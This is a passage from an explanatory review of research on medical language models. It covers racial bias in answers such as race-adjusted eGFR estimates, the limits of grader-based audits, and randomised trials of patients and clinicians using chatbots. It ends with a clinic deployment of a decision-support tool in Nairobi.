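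The pairwise results suggest caution in treating doctors' answers as the standard. Graders usually saw no difference in bias between the two answers. When they did, both expert groups more often judged Med-PaLM 2's answer less biased. On ordinary questions, they preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to physicians' answers more often than to those of the older Med-PaLM.

Graders who look only for bias may also find more of it. Pfohl and colleagues point out that some graders may have marked an answer as biased because it was poor in other ways, which makes the bias rates in their study hard to compare with those from the first Med-PaLM study.

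### The errors that graders missed

Pfohl and colleagues also asked Med-PaLM 2 the nine questions from Omiye and colleagues. Five physicians and five equity experts graded each answer. Because the questions target known falsehoods, this part of the study tested the graders as well as the model.

Med-PaLM 2's answers about the genetic basis of race, lung capacity and brain size were sound, and the equity experts agreed that they contained no bias. The model repeated the false claim about racial differences in skin thickness, which only one of the five physicians and one of the five equity experts flagged. It also recommended eGFR calculators with a race coefficient over the newer ones without it, and most graders did not report bias in that answer. For each of the nine questions, at most three of the five graders in a group flagged the answer.

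So the graders missed the very failure that a kidney clinic would most want to find. A low rate of reported bias can mean that a model's answers are sound, or that the graders didn't recognise the errors. Ignoring chance, the rate that graders report is:

reported rate = (share of biased answers × chance of noticing) + (share of sound answers × chance of a false alarm)

Suppose 30 percent of one model's answers contain a subtle error that graders notice one time in five. If the graders raise no false alarms, they will report a bias rate of 6 percent. If another model makes blatant errors in 10 percent of its answers and graders notice nine out of ten, they will report 9 percent. The first model would look safer even though its answers contain errors three times as often.

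The rule for combining votes matters nearly as much. If each of five graders has an independent 20 percent chance of noticing an error, at least one will notice it 67 percent of the time, but a majority will notice it only 6 percent of the time. However, counting a single flag also produces more false alarms. If each grader independently flags 5 percent of sound answers by mistake, about 23 percent of sound answers will get at least one flag, and someone will have to review them all.

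Pfohl and colleagues mention fatigue and the breadth of the concepts as possible reasons for the missed errors. Physicians who had used race-adjusted calculators for years might also not have thought of them as biased, and equity experts might not have known which equation was current. Graders who are asked whether an answer contains bias have to supply that knowledge themselves. They need much less of it to judge whether the answer recommends an equation with a race coefficient, but questions this specific will only catch errors that the rubric's writers thought of.

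### When the right answer should change

Counterfactual pairs depend less on graders, because the tester can compare the two answers. A difference is evidence of bias only if the correct answer is the same for both patients, and sometimes it isn't. The table gives three questions that an adult in the United States might ask in December 2026.

| Question | Should the answer differ for a Black and a white patient? |
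|---|---|
| What is my eGFR if my creatinine is 3.6? | No. The current US equation does not use race. |
| Could an old eGFR have cost me time on the transplant list? | Yes. The old race coefficient delayed only Black candidates. |
| What does the US version of FRAX give as my fracture risk? | Yes, because the calculator uses race, although specialists disagree about whether it should. |

The counterfactual rubric in EquityMedQA therefore asks graders whether the ideal answers to the two questions differ. Equity experts answered yes more often than physicians did. When graders judged that the ideal answers were the same, they reported more bias if the model's answers differed, but when they judged that the ideal answers differed, reported bias had no clear relationship to whether the model's answers did. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that the rubric needs more work for such cases.

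A model can also give Black and white patients the same wrong answer. If it tells both groups that old eGFR results didn't affect anybody's waiting time, it misinforms the Black patients who may be entitled to a correction.

### Separating bias from noise

The tester also needs to know how often a model changes its answer when the same question is repeated. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, call this the noise floor. One small model in their audit, Ministral 3, gave different pain ratings in 35 percent of pairs of identical questions. If 35 percent of that model's ratings also changed when a tester changed the patient's race, race might have had no effect.

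One remedy is to compare majority answers over repeated runs. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) describes a test that asks each multiple-choice question five times before a change and five times after, and records bias only if the majority answer shifts. This filters out much of the noise, but it can also miss a real danger. If a model gives the wrong answer to a Black patient in two runs out of five and to a white patient in none, the majority answers match and the test records no bias. Majority voting is therefore a poor way to detect withdrawn guidance in a model's answers, because even an occasional wrong answer matters.

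Young and Matthews kept the individual answers and compared them with the noise floor. In November 2026 they tested 17 models, some with several settings, on 50 pain cases written by a clinician and six they wrote themselves. They varied the patient in each case across four races and two sexes. In one version the text stated the patient's race and sex, and in another only a name suggested race. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and chose whether to give an opioid.

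None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. On the clinician's cases, the largest difference in pain rating was 0.17 points. Six differences remained significant under a less strict correction within a single model and setting, and all six involved higher pain ratings or more opioids for Black patients. Changing the patient's identity altered answers more often than repeating the same question did, by a median of half a percentage point.

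The opioid results are weaker evidence against bias. For some comparisons, the data could not rule out a difference of 16 percentage points in how often patients were offered the drug or given the higher dose. The models differed far more from one another. A white man got the high dose in 6 to 93 percent of responses, depending on the model and its settings. A hospital's choice of model could therefore greatly affect pain treatment even if no model treated patients differently by race.

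In an early trial of the method, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied that number every time. Young and Matthews removed the rating because a copied number can't reveal bias. But many real notes contain a pain score, so the trial version may have been closer to some clinical uses than its replacement.

These results are more reassuring than those for GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose answers about pain patients differed by race and sex in an earlier audit. But the panel included cheaper models such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, not the strongest available in late 2026, and every model answered one prompt in a fixed format. The task also did not call for a race-based formula.

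### FairMedQA

A 2025 benchmark called FairMedQA seems to contradict this. According to Young and Matthews, it has 4,806 counterfactual question pairs built from 801 clinical vignettes, and the accuracy of 12 models differed by 3 to 19 percentage points between demographic groups.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the questions were made. In an early version of the benchmark, a language model rewrote each vignette up to three times, looking for a version that another model would answer wrongly. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the gaps on the resulting questions will tend to be larger than the gaps on questions that weren't selected for causing errors.

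The rewrites also changed much more than race. One pair described a 67-year-old man with ringing in his ears after chemotherapy for bladder cancer. In one version he was white, heterosexual and affluent, and a devoted team at a famous cancer centre had treated him. In the other he was Black, bisexual and poor. He had seen a rotating team at a community clinic, felt confused about his treatment, and could not get certain standard drug regimens because of his insurance.

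The question was how the drug that damaged the patient's hearing attacks cancer. Answering correctly depends on recognising the drug as cisplatin, a standard treatment for this cancer. In the Black patient's version, he couldn't get some standard regimens, which is a medical reason to doubt that he received cisplatin. A wrong answer could result from his race, his income, the extra text or that clue, so the gap can't be attributed to race alone. A clinic should still worry about a model that loses accuracy when a note describes chaotic, underfunded care, because real notes describe such care too.

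### Twenty thousand kidney estimates

The kidney formula allows a cleaner test because the tester can change a patient's race and calculate the rest. In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) generated 20,000 imaginary patients with random ages, sexes, creatinine levels and races (Black or white). They asked GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate each patient's GFR.

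They then looked for the equation that best described each model's answers. They gave it the same form as the 2009 CKD-EPI equation, in which several factors multiply together. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so ordinary linear regression can estimate each factor:

log eGFR = log μ + β₁ log min(Scr/α, 1) + β₂ log max(Scr/α, 1) + age × log γ + log δ [if female] + log ε [if Black]

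Here α is the constant written as κ in the earlier equations. If the factor of interest, ε, is 1.15, the model's estimate is on average 15 percent higher for a Black patient than for a white patient with the same age, sex and creatinine.

| Source of the estimates | Multiplier for Black patients | Average eGFR of the simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 equation | none | 92.7 |
| 2009 equation | 1.159 | 97.4 |
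| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 | 96.2 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 | 111.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 | 108.9 |

GPT-4's multiplier was almost the same as the old race coefficient, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was larger. If Claude estimated a white man's eGFR at 17, it would on average estimate about 21 for a Black man with the same blood result, and the threshold for transplant waiting time lies between those two values. Gemini's multiplier was statistically different from 1, but it changed the estimate by less than 1 percent, which would rarely matter to a patient.

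GPT-4's estimates averaged about 20 percent higher than those of the 2021 equation. A race multiplier of 1.153 applied to half the patients can't explain a gap that large, so the estimates for white patients must also have been too high on average. If only the racial difference had been removed, GPT-4 would have passed a pair test, but its estimates would still have been inaccurate.

The large sample makes the multipliers precise, but they are still averages. The method can't distinguish a model that adds 15 percent for every Black patient from one that adds about 30 percent for half of them and nothing for the rest. Han and colleagues add that a finding of no bias could reflect a badly chosen equation or missing inputs. They present the method as a way to flag possible bias, and it works well for that. It needs no graders, so the audit can find the old coefficient without anyone having to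 recognise it.

Although the paper appeared in 2026, all three models date from 2023 or 2024, so these figures describe older models. The models also worked without tools. A product that passes the inputs to a calculator would return whatever result that calculator's equation produces.

### Newer models

Audits of later models give mixed results, partly because they give the models different tasks. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* compared the accuracy of diagnoses for patients of different races. In the tests without images, GPT-5 showed no significant differences, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed four in total. Across the 108 such comparisons for the three models, chance alone would be expected to produce about five significant differences.

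Models seem to do worse when they invent the patient. Scimex's *New AI models still reproduce racial and gender stereotypes in medicine* describes a study in which o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 wrote 36,000 clinical vignettes. The researchers compared the patients' races with the actual distribution for each condition. o3-mini misrepresented race in 78 percent of conditions and DeepSeek-R1 in 89 percent, compared with 67 percent for the older GPT-4. These percentages are consistent with a list of only nine or eighteen conditions, so the gap between GPT-4 and o3-mini may be one or two conditions. The finding matters most to medical schools that use models to write teaching cases. It matters less to patients who describe their own symptoms to a chatbot, because they supply the details that these models got wrong.

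A newer version of a model can also give inappropriate answers to prompts that an older one handled well. For *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals wrote 376 prompts intended to provoke unsafe, inaccurate, biased or privacy-violating answers. GPT-4 gave inappropriate answers to 16 percent of them and the later GPT-4o to 20.4 percent. Updated models gave inappropriate answers to 21.5 percent of the prompts that GPT-3.5 had answered appropriately. The number of responses implies that each model answered each prompt once, so some of these reversals were probably due to chance. They are still a good reason to repeat an audit after every update.

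None of these newer audits included a prompt for an eGFR or a normal lung volume. Equal pain ratings or diagnoses don't show that a model has stopped using old race-based formulas, because a model may handle one task fairly and another badly. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, describes one study in which GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging less often for underrepresented racial groups and another in which its diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly by race. The firmest evidence on race-based formulas is still about models that developers have since replaced, so a clinic would have to test its current system itself.

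### From an audit to a clinic

A model's failure rate in a clinic may differ from its rate in an audit because people in the clinic ask different questions from the ones the audit's writers chose. Suppose the rates of bias that equity experts reported for Med-PaLM 2 were accurate and held in a clinic. If 1 percent of the clinic's questions resembled EquityMedQA and the rest resembled ordinary health searches, 3.1 percent of answers would contain bias. If 20 percent resembled EquityMedQA, the figure would be 4.9 percent. The clinic has to estimate that share from its own conversations, because an audit can't supply it.

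The share will also differ by failure. Few patients are likely to ask about skin thickness in Black and white people, but a medical student could easily ask how to calculate eGFR. In 2023, the lung error appeared only when the question mentioned race. A patient might never mention race, while a product connected to the medical record could add it to every question automatically. The same model could therefore fail often in the product and rarely in a plain chat window.

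Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't allow direct conclusions about harm in a particular use or population. Whether anyone would act on a wrong answer is especially uncertain. Most of the physicians who read Med-PaLM 2's recommendation of race-adjusted calculators did not flag it, which suggests that some doctors would miss the same mistake at work. But those physicians were only grading text. They had no patient to treat and no laboratory report showing a different eGFR. To learn how people would act on such an answer, researchers have to give them a decision to make and observe what they choose.

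## Randomised experiments with people using a model

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked them to decide what to do, collecting the answers between August and October 2024. Each of the ten scenarios addressed the participant as the patient, such as a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden severe headache at the cinema. The text included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out which details mattered.

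For a given scenario, each participant chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind that choice. Three doctors had agreed on the correct level for each scenario. Four other doctors had listed the conditions worth considering, and naming any one of these counted as correct.

The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers), or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

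The models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. According to heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, people using them did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, compared with 47 percent for the control group. The control group was also more likely to name the most serious conditions.

The groups did not differ detectably in disposition, the level of care people chose. Across all four groups, people chose the right level 43 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by guessing, and they tended to underestimate the urgency. With 600 responses per group, the trial could have missed a true difference of about five percentage points in either direction. The Oxford team writes on its web page about the study that people "are better off using online searches" or their own judgement. That fairly describes the results for naming conditions, but Bean and colleagues found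 no such disadvantage in choosing care, which matters more to a patient.

### Where the information was lost

To find out where things went wrong, Bean and colleagues searched each conversation for the conditions the model had mentioned.

| Percentage of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
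| Model alone chose the right disposition | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |

The first loss occurred when people described the scenario to the models. Given the full scenario, the models nearly always named a relevant condition, but in conversation they mentioned one only about 69 percent of the time (64 percent in Raman and colleagues' breakdown of the same experiment). Command R+ was the weakest model at naming conditions alone and the strongest in conversation, although the margins of error are too wide to be sure it was the strongest.

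The second loss occurred between the conversation and the participants' final answers, fewer than 34.5 percent of which contained a relevant condition. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34 percent of those were on the doctors' lists. Of the conditions that participants named, 38.7 percent were on the lists, so picking at random from the models' suggestions would have been nearly as accurate.

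Bean and colleagues also read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information the model needed, and in nine of those the user never added more symptoms. One person with the gallstones scenario asked about stomach pain without saying where it was, how bad it was or how often it came.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a minor term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In another, it recommended that a British user call an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

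In one pair of conversations, two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in this scenario came from bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but only the second person mentioned an important detail, that the headache had come on suddenly. A doctor would have asked the first person how the headache began. The failure therefore seems to be due as much to GPT-4o not asking as to its sensitivity to wording.

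Some users made the task harder by asking narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. Two seemed to trust the model because it sounded human or confident. But one user noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms of a kidney stone, corrected it and reached the right answer. Thirty conversations are too few to show how often these things happen.

### Exam questions and simulated users

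Exam questions would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score with how well people did using that model on the matching scenario. The two were largely unrelated. In several cases a model scored above 80 percent on the exam questions while its users scored below 20 percent. Some of the exam scores are unreliable, since only six questions covered tinnitus and ten covered bleeding around the brain. This would weaken any relationship, but it can't explain gaps of 60 points.

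The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which played a patient with no medical knowledge and consulted each of the three models. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 percent of the time and chose the right disposition 57 percent of the time, well above the human results. They also behaved far too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right disposition or all ten chose a wrong one.

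Simulated patients' scores weakly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. When the simulated disposition score for a scenario was 10 points higher, the human score was about 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, simulated and human scores were unrelated. These estimates are rough because each model had only ten scenarios, but a developer who had relied on the simulation would have expected the product to perform much better than it did with people.

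### How far the result holds today

The models that Bean and colleagues tested were nearly two years old when the results appeared in February 2026. A better model could reduce the first loss by asking for the missing details, and the second by recommending one course of action instead of listing possibilities. We do not yet know whether current models do this well enough to help people.

Few newer experiments measure decisions. Huazhong University of Science and Technology ran a much larger one between April and July 2025, registered as *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. It assigned 6,360 people to use DeepSeek or a search engine and asked them for a diagnosis and a level of care. The university does not appear to have published the results.

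Other evidence on newer models is indirect. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models, without human users, on 45 patient cases, ten times each. The best, o1-mini, chose the right level of care 78 percent of the time, and newer models were not better overall. The newest models tested, such as o4-mini, date from 2025, so the results provide little evidence about the systems people use now.

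*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) addresses the first loss. Across four studies, 163 people brought their own health questions to a chatbot. Participants valued being asked for details, even if they had to wait several turns for an answer. In a randomised comparison, they rated a chatbot that asked for context as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to them than a standard one.

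The participants in Sayres and colleagues' study had real concerns, which answers one objection to Bean and colleagues' study. But Sayres and colleagues measured ratings, and a high rating is poor evidence of a good decision. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants who didn't know the source rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers, and said they would act on the inaccurate ones. A chatbot could therefore become more pleasant and persuasive without helping more people get to the right place for care.

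Nobody in the trial was ill, which could push the results either way. A sick person knows exactly where it hurts and has a strong reason to keep asking, whereas participants earned a flat £2.25. But participants could also look back at a tidy description of the case and had no fear or pain to distract them. The scenarios covered common conditions, which may have helped the control group, since many people can recognise a cold or hay fever without a computer.

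The scoring is a more serious problem for the headline figures. Somebody who decided to go to hospital because "a headache that sudden can't be good" made a sound decision, but scored nothing for conditions because they hadn't named one. Asking for "all" relevant conditions and accepting a single match also favours long answers. A model can easily write a long list, while participants named 1.33 conditions on average. Part of the drop from 95 percent to 34 therefore reflects how many conditions each listed. The gap was much smaller in the disposition results, which don't have this problem.

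### A symptom checker that helped

Software can help people decide where to seek care. *Technology-Supported Self-Triage Decision Making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, March 2024) compared ChatGPT with Ada, a symptom-checker app that had done well in earlier tests. Each of 600 people in Germany was given one of 27 cases that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care, then saw the advice that either Ada or ChatGPT had given for the case and chose again.

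| Correct decisions (%) | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 53.2 | 64.5 | 54.8 | 54.2 |
| Emergencies | 63.6 | 81.8 | 68.2 | 90.9 |
| Needs a doctor, not urgently | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 85.7 |
| Self-care | 13.1 | 36.9 | 16.3 | 8.1 |

Nearly all of Ada's advantage came from cases that people could safely manage at home. Participants started out very cautious about these, and ChatGPT made them more so. Both tools seemed to help with emergencies, but there were only about 22 responses per group, so neither improvement was statistically significant. On these figures, a health service worried about crowded waiting rooms would prefer Ada, but there is little evidence on whether either tool would reduce missed emergencies such as heart attacks.

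Participants read a finished page of advice instead of using either tool themselves. The researchers gave ChatGPT the whole case, which removes the first of the two losses in the UK trial. In live use, Ada might have another advantage, because a symptom checker asks a fixed series of questions and relies less on users to volunteer the important facts.

Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 people who used one of the tools live. Some found ChatGPT's answers generic. Others felt overwhelmed by the number of possible diagnoses and decided to see a doctor quickly to settle the matter. In HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System*, Kopka argues that language models have more potential inside quality-assured symptom checkers, where they could explain recommendations, than in general chat windows.

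### Clinicians with written cases

Experiments with doctors were also disappointing at first. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from late 2023 in which 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases drawn from real patients. All could use their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

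Participants' median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. The data were compatible with an effect between a loss of 4 points and a gain of 8. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, the result that attracted the most attention.

The comparison with GPT-4 alone has several limitations. The researchers had refined their prompt by trial and error, while the physicians wrote their own, and 14 of the 50 physicians had used a language model at most once. The scoring also rewarded thorough written answers, which a model produces in seconds but a doctor with ten minutes per case may not have time to write. Clinicians had already examined the patients and selected the facts for the case descriptions, so the 92 percent doesn't cover that part of diagnosis, where the first loss occurred in the UK trial.

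A later trial of treatment decisions was more encouraging. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes how 92 physicians worked through five cases with or without GPT-4. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review from October 2026, reports that those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher, with a plausible range of 2.7 to 10.2, and took about two minutes longer per case. The review warns against concluding that models help more with treatment than with diagnosis, since the two trials differed in their tasks, information and scoring. The extra time might also account for some of the gain.

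In the most informative recent experiment, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues studied individual decisions. They built CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited source supported it, and could change their own answer.

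After physicians consulted CORA, their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. No physicians were randomly assigned to reconsider their answers without help, so a second look may explain a little of the improvement, though probably not much. CORA alone was right about 88 percent of the time on the questions that three physicians had rated, so an assistant again seems to have done better alone than doctors did with it.

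### Following wrong advice

Accuracy can improve on average even if the model's advice leads some people to abandon a correct answer. Both Chanda et al. and Kopka et al. counted how often people who started with the right answer changed it after seeing wrong advice.

| Who saw the wrong advice | Gave up a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Physicians who thought a citation supported CORA's answer | 15 of 23 |
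| Physicians who thought no citation did | 2 of 25 |
| Laypeople shown Ada's advice | 8 of 29 |
| Laypeople shown ChatGPT's advice | 14 of 36 |

Overall, about a third of people gave way, and the physicians were no more resistant than the laypeople. The counts for laypeople need some caution because Kopka and colleagues report 170 initially wrong answers in the Ada group, but the group's accuracy, reported in the same passage, implies only about 141.

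The first two rows differ sharply. When CORA was right, physicians were much more likely to adopt its answer if a citation supported it (77 percent instead of 34). They were also more likely to adopt a wrong answer when a citation seemed to support it, whereas a safety feature should make that less likely. The citations may not have caused this, because the physicians themselves judged which ones were supportive. Those already inclined to believe CORA could have read its sources more generously, despite being told to judge the answer and the sources separately.

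A model's wrong advice may mislead even physicians trained in AI literacy, as it did in a trial described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). Sánchez treats this and similar findings as early signals because each comes from a single study or a limited design.

### Biased advice

Advice that is wrong for one group of patients can lead an otherwise fair decision-maker to make unfair decisions. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) showed this in an experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians. Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man having a mental health emergency. For each call, they chose to send medical help or, if they thought the man might become violent, the police. The researchers randomly varied whether the man was Black or white,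 and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim.

Without advice, neither group of participants treated the men differently by race or religion. Other participants got advice from a version of GPT-2 that the researchers had trained to recommend calling the police more often for Black and Muslim men. Some received the advice as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), and others received it as a notice that the model had flagged the call for risk of violence.

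| Odds of calling the police | No advice | Biased instruction | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, Black compared with white men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians, Muslim men compared with others | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts, Black compared with white men | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts, Muslim men compared with others | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. If clinicians called the police for 30 percent of white men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean they did so for about 40 percent of Black men in the same situation. Only the four ratios for the biased instruction were statistically significant. Clinical experience did little to reduce the effect of that instruction.

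Adam and colleagues conclude that flags let people keep their own unbiased judgement. For race, the clinicians' results alone don't quite establish this, because the plausible range for the flag extends to 1.65, which includes the figure for the instruction. There is stronger evidence that flags influence clinicians less than instructions do. When the biased model recommended calling the police, an instruction nearly tripled the odds that clinicians would do so, while a flag had no detectable effect. But flags also made good advice less influential. With the unbiased model, an instruction multiplied clinicians' odds of calling the police by 2.7, and a flag by only 1.6.

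Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether doctors accept the same advice equally for different patients. Fifty US physicians watched an actor describe a chest problem. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, reading the same script. The physicians answered four questions, saw or asked for GPT-4's advice, and could then revise their answers. Physicians' scores rose from 47 to 65 percent for the white man and from 63 to 80 percent for the Black woman.

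The equal gains are mildly reassuring, but GPT-4's advice did not vary with the patient's race or sex, so the trial can't show how doctors respond to biased advice. The trial also used only one case, with 25 physicians per group, and changed race and sex together. Such results can go out of date quickly. During the study, GPT-4 consistently recommended sending the patient to the emergency department. When the researchers tried the same prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days, the wrong answer that 62 percent of the physicians had given at first.

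### What this implies for race-based guidance

None of these experiments gave people a race-based formula, so they are evidence about the later steps of the harm pathway only by analogy. In the closest one, by Adam and colleagues, participants followed advice that depended on a man's race, but they were judging whether someone might be violent, which is a very different task from interpreting an eGFR.

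Suppose a family doctor asks a model about the 55-year-old Black man with a creatinine of 3.6. The model answers that his eGFR is 20.8 and cites the 2009 equation. The citation is genuine and fully supports the number. If Chanda and colleagues' result applies here, a doctor who checks the source could become more confident in the outdated answer. She would need to ask whether the source is current, which the physicians in that study were not asked to judge.

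A doctor who uses a model to calculate an eGFR may also be easier to mislead than the people in the table of wrong advice. The table counts only people who had already reached a correct answer, which gave them a reason to hesitate before accepting the advice. The doctor usually has no figure of her own to compare with the model's.

Rewording the advice might help less here than it did on the crisis line. "eGFR 20.8 by the 2009 equation, which adjusts for race" is closer to a flag than "not yet eligible for transplant listing", and it names the equation. But crisis-line participants who saw a flag could judge the danger themselves from the call summary. Nobody can tell from a creatinine of 3.6 whether 20.8 or 19.1 is the right estimate, so the new wording would help only a doctor who knows that US laboratories have dropped the 2009 equation.

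The second loss in the UK trial could help or harm patients. A man who forgets most of a long reply may forget a wrong number it contained or the advice to see a kidney specialist.

A direct test would randomly assign family doctors to see a reply that uses either the old or the current equation, for a patient whose eligibility depends on which equation is used. It would then record whether they refer him to a transplant centre. The test should also vary whether the laboratory's own eGFR appears beside the reply, since seeing it could alert the doctor to the mistake.

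## Studies in working clinics

In a working clinic, the patients are ill, the clinicians are short of time and the records are often incomplete. The largest studies of a language model under these conditions come from Penda Health, a company that runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients usually see a clinical officer, who has completed three years of training and a one-year internship.

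### AI Consult in Nairobi

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that checks the officer's work during the visit. Whenever the officer moves on from one of five parts of the record (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines), the software sends everything recorded so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the officer may open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer still makes the decision.

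From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. The study compared 57 officers who had it with 49 who did not. Korom and colleagues give the total as 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

A panel of 108 physicians who knew nothing about the tool checked the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits for errors. The table covers the main period, which began on 1 March. The error rates are calculated from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report.

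| Type of error | Without AI Consult (% of visits) | With AI Consult (% of visits) | Relative reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28 | 19 | 32 |
| Choice of tests | 35 | 31 | 10 |
| Diagnosis | 35 | 29 | 16 |
| Treatment | 57 | 49 | 13 |

When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than they would have by chance. Random disagreement like this is more likely to hide an improvement than to create a false one. Officers with the tool also wrote more, which is a bigger concern. By the end of the study, their typical note had 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others. A physician who reads only the note can't tell whether an officer didn't ask a question or asked it and didn't record the answer, so some of the improvement may be better record-keeping.

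The measured benefits were larger when language models rated the notes than when physicians did. GPT-4.1's ratings, for example, showed a 21.5 percent reduction in treatment errors. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because a language model had been checking the officers' notes all along.

Even when the tool's last response on treatment was green, physicians found a treatment error in 34 percent of visits, compared with 68 percent when it was red.

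The study did not detect a benefit to patients. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of patients whose officer had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39 percent of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' behaviour may also be a poor guide to the quality of care, because they were less likely to seek care elsewhere after receiving inappropriate medicines (7.9 percent) than after receiving only appropriate ones (12.3 percent).

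### How the rollout changed the results

An earlier version of AI Consult gave feedback only when an officer clicked a button, and officers used it in about 60 percent of visits. For the new version, Penda first tried running the check when a patient was about to leave for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back, so Penda changed the check to run when the officer leaves a field.

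Penda tracked how many visits ended with a red alert unresolved. For officers without the tool, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen. At first, 35 to 40 percent of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so the alerts were changing very little. Staff who watched officers at work found that the tool's responses often arrived too late to be useful.

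Penda's engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds, and its clinical staff revised prompts that called for tests the clinics didn't have. Managers and colleagues coached the officers, who also saw how their record of resolving alerts compared with their peers'. The share of visits left in red fell to 20 percent among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40 percent among those without it.

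The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3 percent in the first month to 12.7 percent afterwards, and the reduction in diagnostic errors grew from 6.4 to 16.0 percent. These estimates are imprecise, and the reduction in testing errors shrank slightly, so chance may explain part of the change. The coaching was about AI Consult's alerts, which only one group could see, so the main results measure the combined effect of the software and the coaching. A clinic that only installs the software would probably see a smaller benefit.

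The median visit also took longer with the tool (16.4 minutes) than without it (13.0 minutes), a serious drawback in a clinic with a queue.

### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, Nature Medicine, June 2026) reports a larger test of whether AI Consult helps patients. The trial began at Penda on 22 April 2025, four days after the rollout study ended. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and analysed data from 9,347 of their patients.

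The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 and lost contact with only 90. Kenyan family physicians then judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

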